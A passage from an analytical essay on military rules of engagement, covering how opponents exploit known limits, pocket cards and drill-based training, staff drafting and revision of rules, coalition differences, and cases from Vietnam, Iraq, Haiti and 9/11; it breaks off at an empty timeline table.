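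A state can also misjudge where the line is. In 1999 Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir, and occupied undefended positions near Kargil without any open use of force. India attacked as soon as it found them, and Pakistan lost what it had taken. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* argues from this case that Altman's theory works only where the other side is reluctant to shoot first, which neither India nor Pakistan has been. Altman himself later found that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his new book on 175 attempts at conquest since 1918.

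In 2016, after militants attacked an Indian army camp, India raided militant camps across the Line of Control. It kept the raids far smaller than the kind of offensive against which Pakistan had threatened to use tactical nuclear weapons. The threat probably helped limit the raids, but India could also use it to estimate how large a raid it could risk.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

One countermeasure is secrecy, which is why the public Department of Defense copy of the standing rules shows hardly any indicators of hostile intent.

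Secrecy helps more when an attacker can avoid the behavior that the rules treat as a sign of attack. If a pilot has to point a certain radar at a ship before he can launch a missile, publishing that indicator helps him little, and harmless pilots will learn to keep their radars off. If he could attack equally well from another height or direction, he will use the published list to choose an approach that isn't on it. A navy should therefore publish the signs that attackers can't avoid and hide the ones they can easily change.

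Secrecy also keeps the rules from people on the same side. Captain Roach, whom Phillips quotes in *Rules of Engagement*, complained in 1983 that planners, tacticians and civilian leaders knew too little about the rules, that forces rarely exercised them, and that too few commanders asked for changes in advance. The standing rules partly address this by leaving the basic self-defense section unclassified, so that commanders at every level can train with it. The rules for a current operation are posted on classified command websites, where a sentry at a checkpoint is unlikely to read them.

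Opponents also learn a little more of a secret rule from each encounter. Commanders could slow this by varying the rules, but their own troops would have to keep up. The rules in Vietnam changed constantly, though for political reasons rather than to deceive anyone, and Drake found that aircrews struggled to know from day to day what they were allowed to do. The head of the Air Force thought they needed a five-page flip chart for Laos alone.

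Varying the tactics puts civilians at less risk than changing the rules. At first the White House approved Rolling Thunder's targets a week at a time, and often fixed the routes and timing too. Parks says this helped the North Vietnamese set missile ambushes along the expected flight paths. More varied routes and timing would have made the ambushes harder, probably at little extra risk to civilians.

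Another defense is to keep a general standard alongside the specific rules. A warship's captain can then fire on a boat whose crew avoids every listed sign of hostile intent, if he judges that it is about to attack. Opponents can no longer be sure that avoiding the listed signs will keep them safe. But the standard relies on the kind of judgment that went wrong when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, and it doesn't help if the captain has come to treat the list as complete.

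Leaders can also hold stronger measures in reserve and release them when an opponent starts to abuse a limit, but this works only if they act quickly. In 1965, after losing its first aircraft to a missile, the United States put a 10-mile no-strike area around Phuc Yen, North Vietnam's main base for jet fighters. The Joint Chiefs repeatedly asked for permission to bomb the base and got it on 24 October 1967, about 27 months later.

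A more precise solution to the problem of the dikes came only in 1972, when American aircraft attacked the guns and radar sites on them with napalm, cluster bombs and strafing. These attacks put the crews and equipment out of action without breaching the dikes and flooding the delta, so the dikes no longer gave them shelter. Washington could probably have allowed this years earlier if it had written the rule to protect the dikes themselves rather than everything on top of them.

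### The case for letting opponents know

A rule can't deter an opponent who has never heard of it. Altman's findings support publishing at least the main limits, since gray areas seem to attract more land grabs than clear borders do. Known limits can also reassure opponents. Washington said openly that it did not intend to invade North Vietnam, and the buffer zone kept most of its bombers away from China. Drake thinks the rules helped keep China and the Soviet Union from intervening. Neither intervened openly the way China had in Korea, though nobody can show what they would have done under looser rules.

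Knowing the rules reassures opponents but also helps them protect themselves. A buffer zone that reassured China also gave North Vietnam somewhere to keep its supplies. Johnson thought this was worth accepting to avoid a wider war. Parks believes that most of the restrictions had little to do with the law of war and that, with fewer of them, the United States would probably have won the campaign at lower cost. His case is stronger on the missile batteries than on the border, because China had less reason to care whether American pilots could shoot first at a battery in a village near Hanoi.

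Governments can also announce the limit and leave the response open, as the public part of the American standing rules does. A foreign captain who reads it learns that threatening a US ship may bring "all necessary means available", but not whether to expect a radio warning or a missile.

### Exploitation or ordinary tactics

Anyone under bombing will move at night and hide, so this behavior doesn't show that an opponent is exploiting a rule. Researchers would need to find behavior that makes little sense without the rule. Parks's observation about the missile sites is this kind of evidence, because there is little reason to give up a good position for one in a village unless the rule protects the battery there.

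Historians could test this by mapping the missile sites around Hanoi. The band between 9 and 10 miles from the center, just inside the prohibited area, has 19/21 the area of the band between 10 and 11 miles. If 40 batteries were placed at random across the two bands, about 19 would be expected inside the line, and the probability of finding 30 or more there would be less than one in a thousand. Batteries tend to thin out with distance from any city, so historians would also need to check that there was no similar drop at 8 or 12 miles.

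Timing would also help show whether opponents were exploiting the rules. If trains stopped hiding in a sanctuary soon after Washington opened it to attack, the rule had probably been the reason they hid there. If they kept waiting there until dark, they were mostly avoiding daylight. In Afghanistan, researchers could compare how often fighters dropped their weapons in areas where troops had narrow self-defense rules and in areas with broad ones. They could also check whether the habit changed around Kunduz after Germany loosened its rules in 2009. A captured order to move a gun into a village because the Americans wouldn't bomb it there would settle the question faster than any of these comparisons.

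## Rules of engagement cards and what soldiers understand

Most American troops learn the rules of engagement from a short briefing and a card rather than from the full instruction, which is 140 pages long and partly secret. Opponents work out the rules by watching what the troops do.

### From the instruction to the pocket

Martins traced how the rules reached a soldier in a typical deployment of the early 1990s. The Joint Chiefs issued a memorandum, and the combatant commander wrote an annex to his operations plan. The task force under him wrote another annex and a card. The division, brigade and battalion could each add an annex and standing procedures. Everyone from the company commander down to the leader of a small team passed the rules on by word of mouth. The meaning could change at any of the nine levels below the Joint Chiefs.

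If each level passes on a given detail correctly 95 percent of the time, the detail gets through all nine levels correctly only 63 percent of the time. A card helps solve this problem because one headquarters writes it and every soldier gets the same words.

Even so, a rule can change a great deal before it reaches a soldier. Under the standing rules, a unit may fire first at someone who shows hostile intent. Martins compared the self-defense rules of four Army units, written when the national rules already allowed this. The 10th Mountain Division required "a clear demonstration of hostile intent in your presence." The 25th Infantry Division mentioned only a "clearly imminent attack", and the 82nd Airborne Division counted the threat of an attack as a hostile act. The 75th Ranger Regiment told its men they could return fire if someone fired on them, but did not mention hostile intent. A Ranger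 who took this literally would wait for the first shot. Martins finds nothing inherently wrong with any of the four texts, which seems generous to the Rangers' version, but he thinks the differences prevent standardized training.

The lawyers who might have explained the Joint Chiefs' original rules didn't always know them. At a worldwide conference of senior Army lawyers in 1993, about a third of those at optional seminars on rules of engagement had worked with these rules before, which the person reporting the figure called "a liberal estimate." Carswell, in *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations*, sees a difficulty at a higher level too, because treaties and customary law are hard to turn into coherent guidance.

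### The Iraq card of 2003

The headquarters for American-led land forces produced a rules of engagement card for Iraq dated 31 January 2003, seven weeks before the invasion. According to Human Rights Watch's *Rules of Engagement for U.S. Military Forces in Iraq*, all US Army and Marine personnel in Iraq received a laminated copy. The table paraphrases the card's contents in their original order.

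| Line | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On order, enemy military and paramilitary forces are declared hostile and soldiers may attack them | Trigger, based on status |
| 1a | Be reasonably certain that the target is a legitimate military one; if not, contact the next higher commander | Procedure |
| 1b | Don't attack anyone who has surrendered or is too sick or wounded to fight | Prohibition |
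| 1c | Don't target civilians, hospitals, mosques, monuments or cultural sites, except in self-defense | Prohibition |
| 1d | Don't fire into civilian areas or buildings unless the enemy is using them or self-defense requires it; minimize collateral damage | Prohibition |
| 1e | Don't target roads, dams and other infrastructure, except in self-defense or on a commander's order; disable rather than destroy | Prohibition |
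| 2 | Use force, including deadly force, to protect yourself, your unit, friendly forces, prisoners, designated people and property, and civilians facing crimes such as murder or rape | Trigger, based on protection |
| 3 | Respect civilians; take their property only with a company-level commander's permission, and give a receipt | Prohibition and procedure |
| 4 | Detain civilians who interfere with the mission, or if self-defense requires it | Trigger for detention |
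| 5 | No looting or war trophies | Prohibition |
| Reminders | Attack the enemy, spare civilians if possible, behave honorably, obey the law of war and report violations | Mostly summary, with one procedure |
| Last line | Follow these rules until your commander orders the change to post-hostilities rules | Procedure |

Only lines 1 and 2 of the card authorize a soldier to shoot, and line 1 takes effect only on a commander's order. Line 2 lists the people a soldier may protect but doesn't explain how to recognize an attack on them. The card doesn't use the terms "hostile act" or "hostile intent", and it has no rule on warnings or on cars that fail to stop. American troops later killed hundreds of civilians when cars failed to stop. Three of the prohibitions also have exceptions for self-defense, so a soldier who misunderstands self-defense will misapply those too.

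The drafters had very little space and were preparing for an invasion; the card's last line refers to different rules for afterward. Longer rules from later in the war, which the Cato Institute quotes, define positive identification almost as the card does, but add that the target must be legitimate "in accordance with these ROE." Those rules then set out categories of targets, which the card lacks, and who may approve each level of damage.

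The version that the 800th Military Police Brigade wrote for Iraq opens, in capital letters, with each soldier's "inherent authority and obligation" to defend himself, his unit and other US forces. The standing rules let a unit commander restrict individual self-defense, but a military policeman who read only this opening could reasonably believe that no officer could order him to hold his fire.

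Ground units adopted opening lines like this one after the Beirut bombing. Martins thinks they leave too much open. They don't tell a soldier whether he may shoot first, or what to do if his commander has forbidden him to carry ammunition.

### Rules as legislation

Martins's broader complaint is that the Army and Marine Corps treat rules of engagement the way governments treat laws. Someone writes a text, others interpret it, and prosecutors deal with the people who break it. Writing a new rule after an incident is easy, and hardly anyone has a reason to remove an old one, so the texts pile up. In Vietnam, the Army was supposed to give each new arrival seven information cards. Some of the soldiers questioned after the My Lai massacre of 1968 had put theirs in their pockets unread. (Martins doesn't blame the rules for My Lai. Nobody needed a card to know that shooting babies was wrong.)

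The comparison with law is weakest when a soldier has to interpret a rule. An executive unsure about a tax deduction can reread the rules and call a lawyer, but an 18-year-old rifleman can do neither. In the Army of 1994, even commanders below brigade level had no lawyer readily available. In Panama in the late 1980s, infantrymen trained to shoot an identified enemy had to judge hostile intent instead. They asked whether a Panamanian soldier who aimed a rifle at them was showing it, and whether it mattered that others had done the same before without firing. Soldiers are unlikely to find the answers to such questions on a pocket card.

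Soldiers can also learn the wrong lesson from prosecutions. After the conviction of Specialist Mowris in Somalia, an Army colonel wrote that some soldiers had become reluctant to fire even when someone fired at them, a problem that took weeks to correct.

Martins's last objection is psychological. He expects soldiers under fire to do what they have practiced, because working memory holds roughly five to nine items and people under stress look for familiar patterns.

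### Four rules and a drill

Martins would replace the changing texts with four permanent rules for every soldier, under the word RAMP:

- R: Return fire with aimed fire, and meet force with necessary force.
- A: Anticipate attack. Use force first only on clear indicators of hostile intent.
- M: Measure the force you use, if time and circumstances permit.
- P: Protect only human life, and property your commander has designated, with deadly force.

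Soldiers would learn these rules the way they learn to clear a jammed rifle. A sergeant demonstrates at full speed, and the soldiers practice the steps under another key word, SPORTS (slap, pull, observe, release, tap, shoot). Later exercises test them until the steps are automatic. To practice using force, they would work through scenarios. Martins drafted nine, closely based on real incidents, and wanted leaders to give higher grades to soldiers who applied the four rules than to those who answered "it all depends." He also describes drilling soldiers to skip the warning shot when a truck is speeding toward their comrades.

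For a new mission, the commander would add to the four rules instead of issuing a new set. Declaring a force hostile would widen A. If he wanted soldiers to guard a fuel depot with deadly force, he would add the depot to P. Three alert levels, practiced in advance, would cover matters such as how ready the unit should be for an attack.

The best reason to accept this plan is that a soldier with a second to decide can use only what he remembers. Careful wording won't help him if he never absorbed it, but an adequate rule that every platoon has practiced at least gives him something to act on and lets his comrades predict what he will do.

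Somebody still has to choose the wording that soldiers will practice, and the A in RAMP leaves the hardest judgment about as hard as before. A may also be stricter than the standing rules, which don't require the signs of hostile intent to be clear. Soldiers can clear a jammed rifle with the same steps every time, but two identical cars approaching a checkpoint may need opposite responses. Training scenarios full of attackers could also make soldiers too quick to see one, as in a navy's simulators. Martins bases his case on incidents, interviews and general research on learning, and he doesn't report a trial in which soldiers who had learned RAMP made better decisions.

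### Britain's yellow card

British soldiers in Northern Ireland carried the Yellow Card, their standing instructions on when they could open fire. The Irish Times' *`Yellow Card' revised six times between 1969 and 1972* reports that ministers approved the instructions at Cabinet level. The six revisions came in just over three years, or about one every six months, which is the kind of constant rewriting Martins objects to. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, William Rodgers, then a defence minister, said the government regretted leaving the decision to individual soldiers so often but thought the instructions were as good as anyone could devise.

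The British Army also trained with scenarios. Imperial War Museums' *Yellow Card* describes a film of seven staged incidents, including drive-by shootings and a suspicious package outside a shop. The question "Do you open fire?" appears in captions without an answer, so the class has to debate it. This is probably a good way to practice judgment, but two instructors could teach different rules from the same film.

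In 1984 the government told Parliament that the card still applied, and that the armed forces had exchanged fire in 73 incidents that year and fired first in 24 (Hansard, 1984). So soldiers under the card evidently didn't always wait for the first shot. The count doesn't show whether they were right to fire, and it leaves out every occasion when they held their fire.

### What soldiers know

Few studies have directly tested what soldiers understand. The closest large-scale evidence comes from the Army's mental health surveys in Iraq. *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics* recounts that in 2006 General George Casey, who commanded the coalition there, asked for an assessment of his force's ethical culture, and the survey included ethics questions for the first time. More than a quarter of the 1,320 soldiers surveyed and nearly a third of the 447 Marines said they had faced ethical situations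 in which they didn't know how to respond.

Those numbers are worrying, but they cover ethics in general. A soldier can know exactly when he may shoot and still not know what to do about a friend who hits a prisoner. The survey also misses people who were confidently wrong about the rules, because they would have reported no difficulty.

*Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics* also lists low levels of training and poor unit discipline as key indicators of misconduct. This fits Martins's view, although bad leadership may cause both the lack of training and the misconduct.

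Experiments with simulated shooting are usually small. *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* studied 24 male soldiers and Marines who had served nearly seven years on average. They faced role players before and after a close-combat course, so the study can show changes over the course but doesn't compare different rules of engagement. A group that small also gives imprecise error rates. If 5 of the 24 men shot an unarmed person, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 42 percent. Published experiments that gave similar soldiers different cards and counted their mistakes are hard to find.

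### Current training

*King of Battle, Your counsel is calling* points to a short permanent list in the Army's training regulation, "The Soldier's Rules." These rules mostly cover the law of war, such as how to treat prisoners, rather than when to fire in self-defense.

Some newer material looks much like what Martins criticized. *Law of War (LoW) Advanced* (2018), an on-screen military course, asks trainees to "describe" how proportionality affects operations in populated areas and to "recognize" how rules of engagement put the law into practice, but neither task requires them to decide whether to shoot. An article in Armed Forces Journal notes that military lawyers often do the teaching, and that soldiers like to tell them, "I'd rather be judged by 12 than carried by six." According to the article, fear of a trial probably does little to guide anyone under fire.

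*Battlefield ethics training* is closer to Martins's approach. It discusses putting ethical problems into demanding field exercises and describes a proposal for officers to work through morally ambiguous cases and then review their decisions. Martins would probably like the exercises but want firmer answers to the cases.

### An experiment with cards and drills

A brigade could test fairly easily whether cards or drills change decisions. It would assign its platoons at random to four groups and give everyone the same briefing on the rules. One group would get only the briefing, one would also get a card, one would also drill with scenarios, and one would get both the card and the drill. Platoons without the drill would spend the same hours on something unrelated, such as first aid.

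A month later, each soldier would take a short quiz on the rules and then face role players in situations he hadn't practiced, most of them harmless. Observers who didn't know which group he was in would count missed threats and false alarms. The quiz matters because a soldier who knows the rule and still shoots the wrong person needs different help from one who never understood it. The brigade should also change one rule the day before a second round of tests, since a card ought to help most when soldiers' habits no longer match the rules.

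If drilling cut false alarms from 20 percent to 10 percent, the brigade would need about 400 soldiers making one decision each to have a good chance of detecting the drop. In practice it would need somewhat more, because soldiers in the same platoon learn from each other. Finding out whether a card helps drilled soldiers more than undrilled ones would take roughly four times as many soldiers.

If the drilled platoons made fewer errors of both kinds and the card added nothing, Martins would be right. If the card helped only after the rule change, commanders should drill the permanent rules and save cards for updates. If the drilled soldiers shot fewer harmless people but missed more attackers, the drill might only have made them slower to fire.

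## How the rules are drafted, rehearsed and changed during an operation

A platoon can practice applying the permanent rules for years, but the rules for a particular mission may be only a few days old when the platoon deploys. The staff has to write them while still planning the operation, and may have to rewrite them when something unexpected happens.

Enclosure J of the Department of Defense instruction gives American staffs ten steps for developing rules of engagement. The steps follow the ordinary stages of military planning, so that the staff develops the rules and the plan together.

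### Writing the rules with the plan

Suppose a task force has to evacuate Americans from a port where militias are fighting. The staff begins with mission analysis, reading the standing rules, the combatant commander's regional rules and any measures higher headquarters have already approved. It looks for limits in American and international law, the host country's law, allies' rules and Security Council resolutions. It also works out what the force will need before, during and after any fighting.

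The staff then checks all this against the commander's guidance. It makes contact early with the headquarters above, below and beside it so that they can all draft at the same time.

Planners next consider the possible courses of action, each of which needs its own rules. The task force might evacuate people by helicopter from the embassy or by ship from the pier. The pier plan may call for tear gas to control a crowd at the gate, for example, while the helicopter plan may not.

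The staff tests each option in a wargame. Officers play out the plan move by move, usually with somebody acting for the opponent, and are supposed to look for any permission that a subordinate will need but a higher headquarters normally keeps. Suppose the officer playing the militia fires on a group of foreign nurses waiting at the gate. The Marine captain there needs measure 009 to protect them, but only the Secretary of Defense can approve it, and there is no time to call Washington. After finding this problem in the wargame, the staff can request the permission in advance or have the nurses wait somewhere safer.

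When comparing the options, the staff also has to consider what happens if a request fails. If a plan needed four approvals, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being granted, it would get all four only 41 percent of the time.

The commander's estimate, which recommends one option, identifies any permissions that only the President or the Secretary can give. The requests normally go in separate messages. The operations order, which tells units to carry out the plan, may list measures that are already approved but normally shouldn't request new ones, presumably because a subordinate could mistake a request for a permission. (An officer who wants to know how to make a request has to be patient. Enclosure J refers him to Enclosure A, which refers him to Enclosure I.)

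The staff then has to get the rules to the people who will use them. Its options include a plain-language version, pocket cards, special instructions and translations for allies. During the operation it keeps a catalog of requests and approvals, monitors training, and makes sure everyone is using the latest version.

The wargame is probably the most valuable step, because discovering that a captain lacks a permission does the least harm there. But it can reveal only the gaps that arise in the scenarios people think to play.

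### Why operations officers own the rules

The director for operations (J-3) runs the planning cell that drafts the rules, with help from the staff's senior lawyer. The plans and policy director (J-5) should play a large part when there is time for slower planning. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) recommends a broader cell, still led by operations staff, that adds policy advisers and specialists in land, air, sea, space and cyberspace operations.

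One good reason for this is that a lawyer can say whether the law allows a ship to fire at a boat moored beside a hospital, but usually knows less about whether the ship would survive the wait for permission. Another is that an operations officer can change the plan if he can't get the rule he wants. Also, most of the choices in a set of rules are between lawful options, so legal expertise alone won't settle them.

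Phillips argues in *Rules of Engagement* that good rules need both the lawyer and the warfighter. He says the reviewer's jobs include checking that nobody has left out a permissible use of force by mistake. He also warns against what the Navy calls "rudder orders", which tell a commander how to fight his own unit. In December 1983, leaders in Washington set the targets, weapons and timing of a carrier air strike on Syrian positions in Lebanon, and Syrian forces shot down two of the aircraft. Phillips uses the raid to show the danger of undue political involvement, though aircraft can be lost under flexible orders too.

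According to the Army's *Rules of Engagement*, commanders typically have a military lawyer brief the staff on the rules during planning and, at least early in an operation, at the daily operations briefing. Officers who hear about the rules only from a lawyer may come to treat them as the lawyer's responsibility.

### Purple, Yellow and Orange

Enclosure I has three sample messages that show how commanders request and change supplemental measures. Two of them concern the same border conflict between two invented countries, Purple and Yellow. US Southern Command, which is responsible for most of Latin America, writes to its task force in Honduras about the conflict, and a later message adds a third country, Orange.

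| | Authorization Serial One | Authorization Serial Two |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Purple and Yellow, both US allies, are provoking each other | The fighting has stopped, but Orange may try to restart it in Yellow's favor |
| Policy | Complete neutrality, with humanitarian aid if necessary | Neutrality between Purple and Yellow, and close surveillance of Orange |
| New measures | 257: stay 50 nautical miles from both coasts. 340: apparently, warn US merchant ships and direct them away | 249A: keep Orange's forces in sight. 288: warn off intruding Orange forces |
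| Lifted | None | 257 |
| Still in force | None listed | 340 |

Each number refers to an entry on the standing list, and the commander fills in the details, such as the 50 miles in measure 257. Using numbers saves words and refers every reader to the same text. It also has a minor security benefit, because a number and its meaning are classified only when they are put together.

But the shorthand can mislead. The second message lifts the 50-mile limit by listing 257 in its fourth paragraph, next to the words "remain outside 50 NM Yellow and Purple coasts." A captain who read only that line would stay at least 50 miles offshore. The closing remarks explain that the limit no longer applies, so the fourth paragraph evidently lists canceled measures. The public can't check this because Pentagon reviewers removed the explanatory notes. Officers trained in the format would know what the paragraph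 is for, though a tired one might still forget which paragraph he was reading.

The second message also tells ships to discourage Orange "using all means short of armed force," but doesn't remind captains that they may still defend their ships.

Serial numbers help commanders keep track of the changes. Every unit numbers its own requests and approvals separately. A combatant commander might answer one unit's Request Serial One with his Approval Serial Five, then another unit's Request Serial Three with his Approval Serial Six. Each approval cites the request it answers.

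This makes it easy to match answers to requests, but harder for a unit to notice a missing message. If a ship has Approval Five and then receives Approval Seven, Six may have been lost or meant for another unit. The sample messages require an acknowledgment, so Southern Command would know that its task force had received the change. Someone in the task force would still have to check that each ship had it.

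The remaining sample comes from a separate scenario that doesn't mention Purple or Yellow. Task Force Romeo asks US Joint Forces Command in Norfolk, Virginia, for measure 110, so that it can use riot control agents, including pepper spray, to protect its people and facilities. It sends the request to a combatant commander because measure 110 is reserved to that level. Its only stated reason is a high rate of indiscriminate crime in the area. A careful commander might also want to know how often criminals had attacked the force, what the guards had tried, and how soon they needed an answer.

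### Haiti, September 1994

In Haiti, the plan changed while the invasion was under way. The United States wanted to restore the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, whom the army had overthrown. The Los Angeles Times' *Intervention May Not Stop Rights Abuse* describes an operations order under which American troops would overpower the Haitian army and police and take full responsibility for keeping order. On 18 September, former President Jimmy Carter reached an agreement with the military rulers. It made the landing easier but required American commanders to cooperate with the Haitian army and police and leave most policing to them. Troops were not supposed to stop the police from beating or even shooting ordinary Haitians unless the violence became widespread.

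This became untenable within two days. Amnesty International's *Fear for safety / Excessive use of force* (1994) dates the first police attacks on crowds to 19 September. On the 20th, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994), five or six policemen with clubs ran at several hundred men standing about 50 yards from the main gate of the seaport. They beat a coconut vendor to death. More than 6,000 American troops were in the country by that evening, and some had watched the police beat civilians and had not stepped in.

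The layered design of the standing rules helps explain why they didn't. Under the current edition, a sergeant at the gate could defend himself or another American on his own authority, but would need authority from Washington to defend a Haitian vendor.

The next day Lieutenant General Hugh Shelton, the American commander, warned Haiti's military leader, Raoul Cedras, who agreed to order the police to change their tactics. Washington announced new measures the same day, but the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that officials denied changing the rules of engagement and said they had merely "accelerated" matters by a few days.

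The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rules of Engagement* reproduces the rules for the troops as printed in a US military newsletter. The rules let soldiers use necessary force to "stop, disarm, and detain" members of the Haitian military, which is hard to reconcile with leaving the local forces alone. The soldiers' cards for the occupation also covered ordinary crime. A soldier who saw someone committing murder, rape or aggravated assault could detain the attacker, with deadly force if necessary.

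If officials were right that these powers were already planned, the planners had written a suitable rule but scheduled it too late in the operation. Enclosure J now tells staffs to consider what rules they need in every phase. In Haiti the accord changed the phases themselves, which is a good reason to prepare rules for more than one course of action.

Washington responded to the killing quickly, in about a day, but it had unusual reasons to hurry because the violence was in the news and Defense Secretary William Perry was discussing it with Aristide. A task force asking for pepper spray is unlikely to get as much attention. The announcement also doesn't show when the soldiers at the gate learned what they were now allowed to do.

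### Drafting with allies

A coalition has to go through the same steps, but its governments may disagree about when force is allowed and may be unable to show each other their rules. Officers who met at the US Naval War College to discuss rules of engagement often knew only their own country's secret rules, or a coalition's, and couldn't share them with everyone in the room. Cole and his coauthors, from the British, Canadian, Australian and American militaries, spent three years writing an unclassified menu of rules that any country could use. They tested drafts on officers at international workshops and naval courses. The Naval War College later published the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, which has a similar purpose.

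The Sanremo menu, unlike the American one, forbids actions by default, except for self-defense and ordinary freedom of navigation. The numbering also differs. In the American menu, 110 refers to riot control agents, but in the Sanremo menu the 110 series covers help for civil authorities, and riot control agents come under 121. A coalition that uses both menus should therefore write out its rules in words and not rely on the numbers.

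Definitions are harder to reconcile than numbers. According to Cole and colleagues, some countries consider defending one's unit an obligation and others only a right. Some let higher commanders limit unit self-defence. National laws may limit when troops can use deadly force to protect property or other people, and governments differ over which treaties bind them. Some governments also accept less harm to civilians than the law of armed conflict allows.

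A coalition could solve this by adopting only what every member permits, but then the most cautious government would set the rules for everyone. The Sanremo drafters advise countries to negotiate instead, and to tell the force commander about any differences that remain. They think agreement on every measure matters less than the commander's knowing what each contingent can do. A matrix can summarize this. Suppose three countries each send a ship to escort a tanker:

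| May the ship... | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| fire first at an attacker? | Yes | Only if the attack is immediate | Yes |
| use deadly force to defend the tanker's crew? | Yes | Yes | No |
| use deadly force to defend its cargo? | No | Yes | No |

The commander would probably put A's ship closest to the tanker. B's rules cover more, but B's captain might have to wait too long. C's ship could watch the outer approaches. Without the matrix, the commander might not learn of C's limits until C's captain held his fire.

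The Army's handbook suggests that staffs also use the matrix to rehearse scenarios, so that units practice under the common rules. The Sanremo handbook recommends that the force commander meet subordinate commanders to check that they understand the rules the same way. The United States already has combined rules with a number of countries, some only for exercises. If American forces under American command can't agree on common rules with their partners, they use their own and must tell them before the operation begins.

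### Delays and outdated copies

Nobody seems to have published figures on how long a typical request takes, or on how many troops have an outdated version of the rules. In the known cases, a decision took about a day in Haiti, no more than a week for the embassy guards in Beirut, and about 27 months for the Phuc Yen air base in North Vietnam. But people remember these cases because of what happened, so the cases are a poor guide to how long a routine request takes. For Haiti, a historian might start with the Center for Law and Military Operations' *Law and military operations in Haiti, 1994-95* (1995), which has more than 400 pages of lessons for military lawyers.

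Some copies of the rules are likely to be out of date. The Army's handbook warns that the rules may be "quite fluid" in the first few days of an operation. To find the current ones, a lawyer may have to consult the standing rules on self-defense, the enclosure for that type of operation, the regional rules, the mission's own rules, and any later messages. The handbook advises him to stay in close touch with the operations center so that he sees new messages at once, and to check the message traffic periodically for any he missed. This advice is sensible, but it can leave a unit dependent on one busy officer to learn of changes to its rules.

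Frequent changes make the problem worse. If a headquarters changes the rules every ten days and the slowest unit takes four days to receive each change, some part of the force is using old rules 40 percent of the time. Making changes half as often would cut that to 20 percent, but some rules would stay wrong for longer. A staff can avoid this tradeoff only by getting changes to the troops faster.

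A soldier with the old card may shoot someone he should have left alone if the rules have become stricter, or stand by when he could have acted if they have become looser. In the Purple and Yellow scenario, a ship that missed the second message would stay 50 miles offshore and might never see Orange's ships arrive. If a headquarters has to choose which changes to send first, it would make sense to send restrictions, unless troops are in danger because their current rules are too tight.

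### Whether revision keeps pace

A headquarters could measure how quickly it revises its rules by recording six timestamps for every change: when the problem appeared, when a unit asked for a new rule, when someone approved it, and when the task force, the unit and the individual soldier each received it. The catalog required by Enclosure J should already contain some of these. Recording each step separately matters because each delay has a different remedy. A slow approval may mean the permission is held at too high a level of command, while a slow delivery means the staff needs a better way to reach the troops.

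The headquarters would need to compare the total delay with how long the situation lasted. Approval within three days may be quick enough for a naval blockade but too late for a riot. If most approvals arrived while the troops still needed them, the rules were being revised fast enough. The headquarters would also have to ask units about requests they never made, because delay figures leave out units that have given up asking.

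To estimate how many soldiers are still using an old rule, inspectors could choose soldiers at random a day after a change and ask each of them to apply the new rule to a simple case. Asking for the serial number of the message would show only whether they had received it. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if all 30 soldiers in a sample answered correctly, as many as one in ten of the whole force could still be using the old rule.

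Exercises can test the process before lives depend on it. The organizers could cancel a permission halfway through, without warning, and check the next morning who was still using it. They could also have the fictional host government sign a peace deal on the day of the invasion, then measure how long the staff took to notice that its rules no longer fitted the mission.

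## What commanders do when the rules do not cover the case

Units will sometimes face situations that no rule covers, however quickly a staff revises its rules. According to the Department of Defense instruction, supplemental measures should convey enough of the policy behind them for commanders to deal with "unforeseen situations" that need an immediate decision. Under the instruction, commanders must also remember that the rules are only a tool and "can never substitute for their sound judgment."

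The sample messages about Purple and Yellow show how this might work. The second lists numbered measures for dealing with Orange's ships and explains the reason for them, which is that the fighting has stopped and Washington doesn't want it to resume. Suppose a ship from a fourth country, Green, arrives with weapons for Yellow. No measure mentions Green, but a captain who knows the policy can reasonably guess that Washington would want him to follow the ship and report it. He still wouldn't know whether he could block its way.

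### Four resources and how they fail

Suppose a US frigate has orders to keep a strait open to merchant ships. An unmanned boat that appears to be full of explosives is ten nautical miles from a friendly country's oil terminal and heading for it at 30 knots, so the captain has 20 minutes to act. His rules cover attacks on ships but don't mention terminals.

The default leaves the captain free to choose his tactics, but that helps only if stopping the boat is part of his mission, and he doesn't know whether it is.

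The captain can also look to the higher commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation is supposed to achieve. Subordinates can follow it when the detailed plan no longer fits, and the standing rules require a commander to consider it before using force for a mission. If the fleet commander wrote "keep oil moving through the strait," the captain should probably stop the boat. If the fleet commander wrote "keep the strait open and avoid a clash with the coastal state," and the coastal state launched the boat, the captain could justify either choice.

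The captain's clearest authority is self-defense, but the boat isn't threatening the frigate or any other US forces. Only the President or the Secretary can authorize the defense of foreign property. A captain who badly wants to act may persuade himself that the boat could turn toward his ship, much as some units in Afghanistan stretched the meaning of "imminent."

The remaining option is to refer the decision to a superior. Even if the radio works, the captain may reach an officer who lacks the authority to decide, and lose his 20 minutes while that officer looks for someone who has it. Once the captain has asked, he will also find it harder to act before the answer comes.

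### The air defense of 11 September 2001

According to the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks, almost everyone responding that morning was improvising. Two agencies shared the response to a hijacking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls civilian air traffic, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, defends the continent's airspace.

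Under their procedure, the pilot of a hijacked airliner would alert a controller by radio or with a special transponder code. The report would go up to FAA headquarters, whose hijack coordinator would ask the Pentagon for an escort. The Pentagon's command center would seek approval from the Secretary of Defense's office, and the order would go down through NORAD. A fighter would follow five miles behind the airliner and watch it. The procedure made sense only if the hijackers didn't try to hide, there was time for all these calls, and nobody meant to crash the plane.

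Only the President or the Secretary of Defense could order the military to shoot down an airliner. Planners of earlier exercises had assumed that the aircraft would come from abroad, which would leave time to identify it.

People lower down moved quickly. Controllers in Boston skipped the procedure and called NORAD's northeastern sector directly just before 8:38, nine minutes before American 11 hit the World Trade Center. This was the longest warning the military got for any of the four aircraft. The sector's commander asked his superior, Major General Larry Arnold, for permission to launch fighters. Arnold recalled telling him to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later." The table gives the timeline for United 93, the last of the four aircraft, and for the order to shoot.

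| Time | Event |
|---|---|
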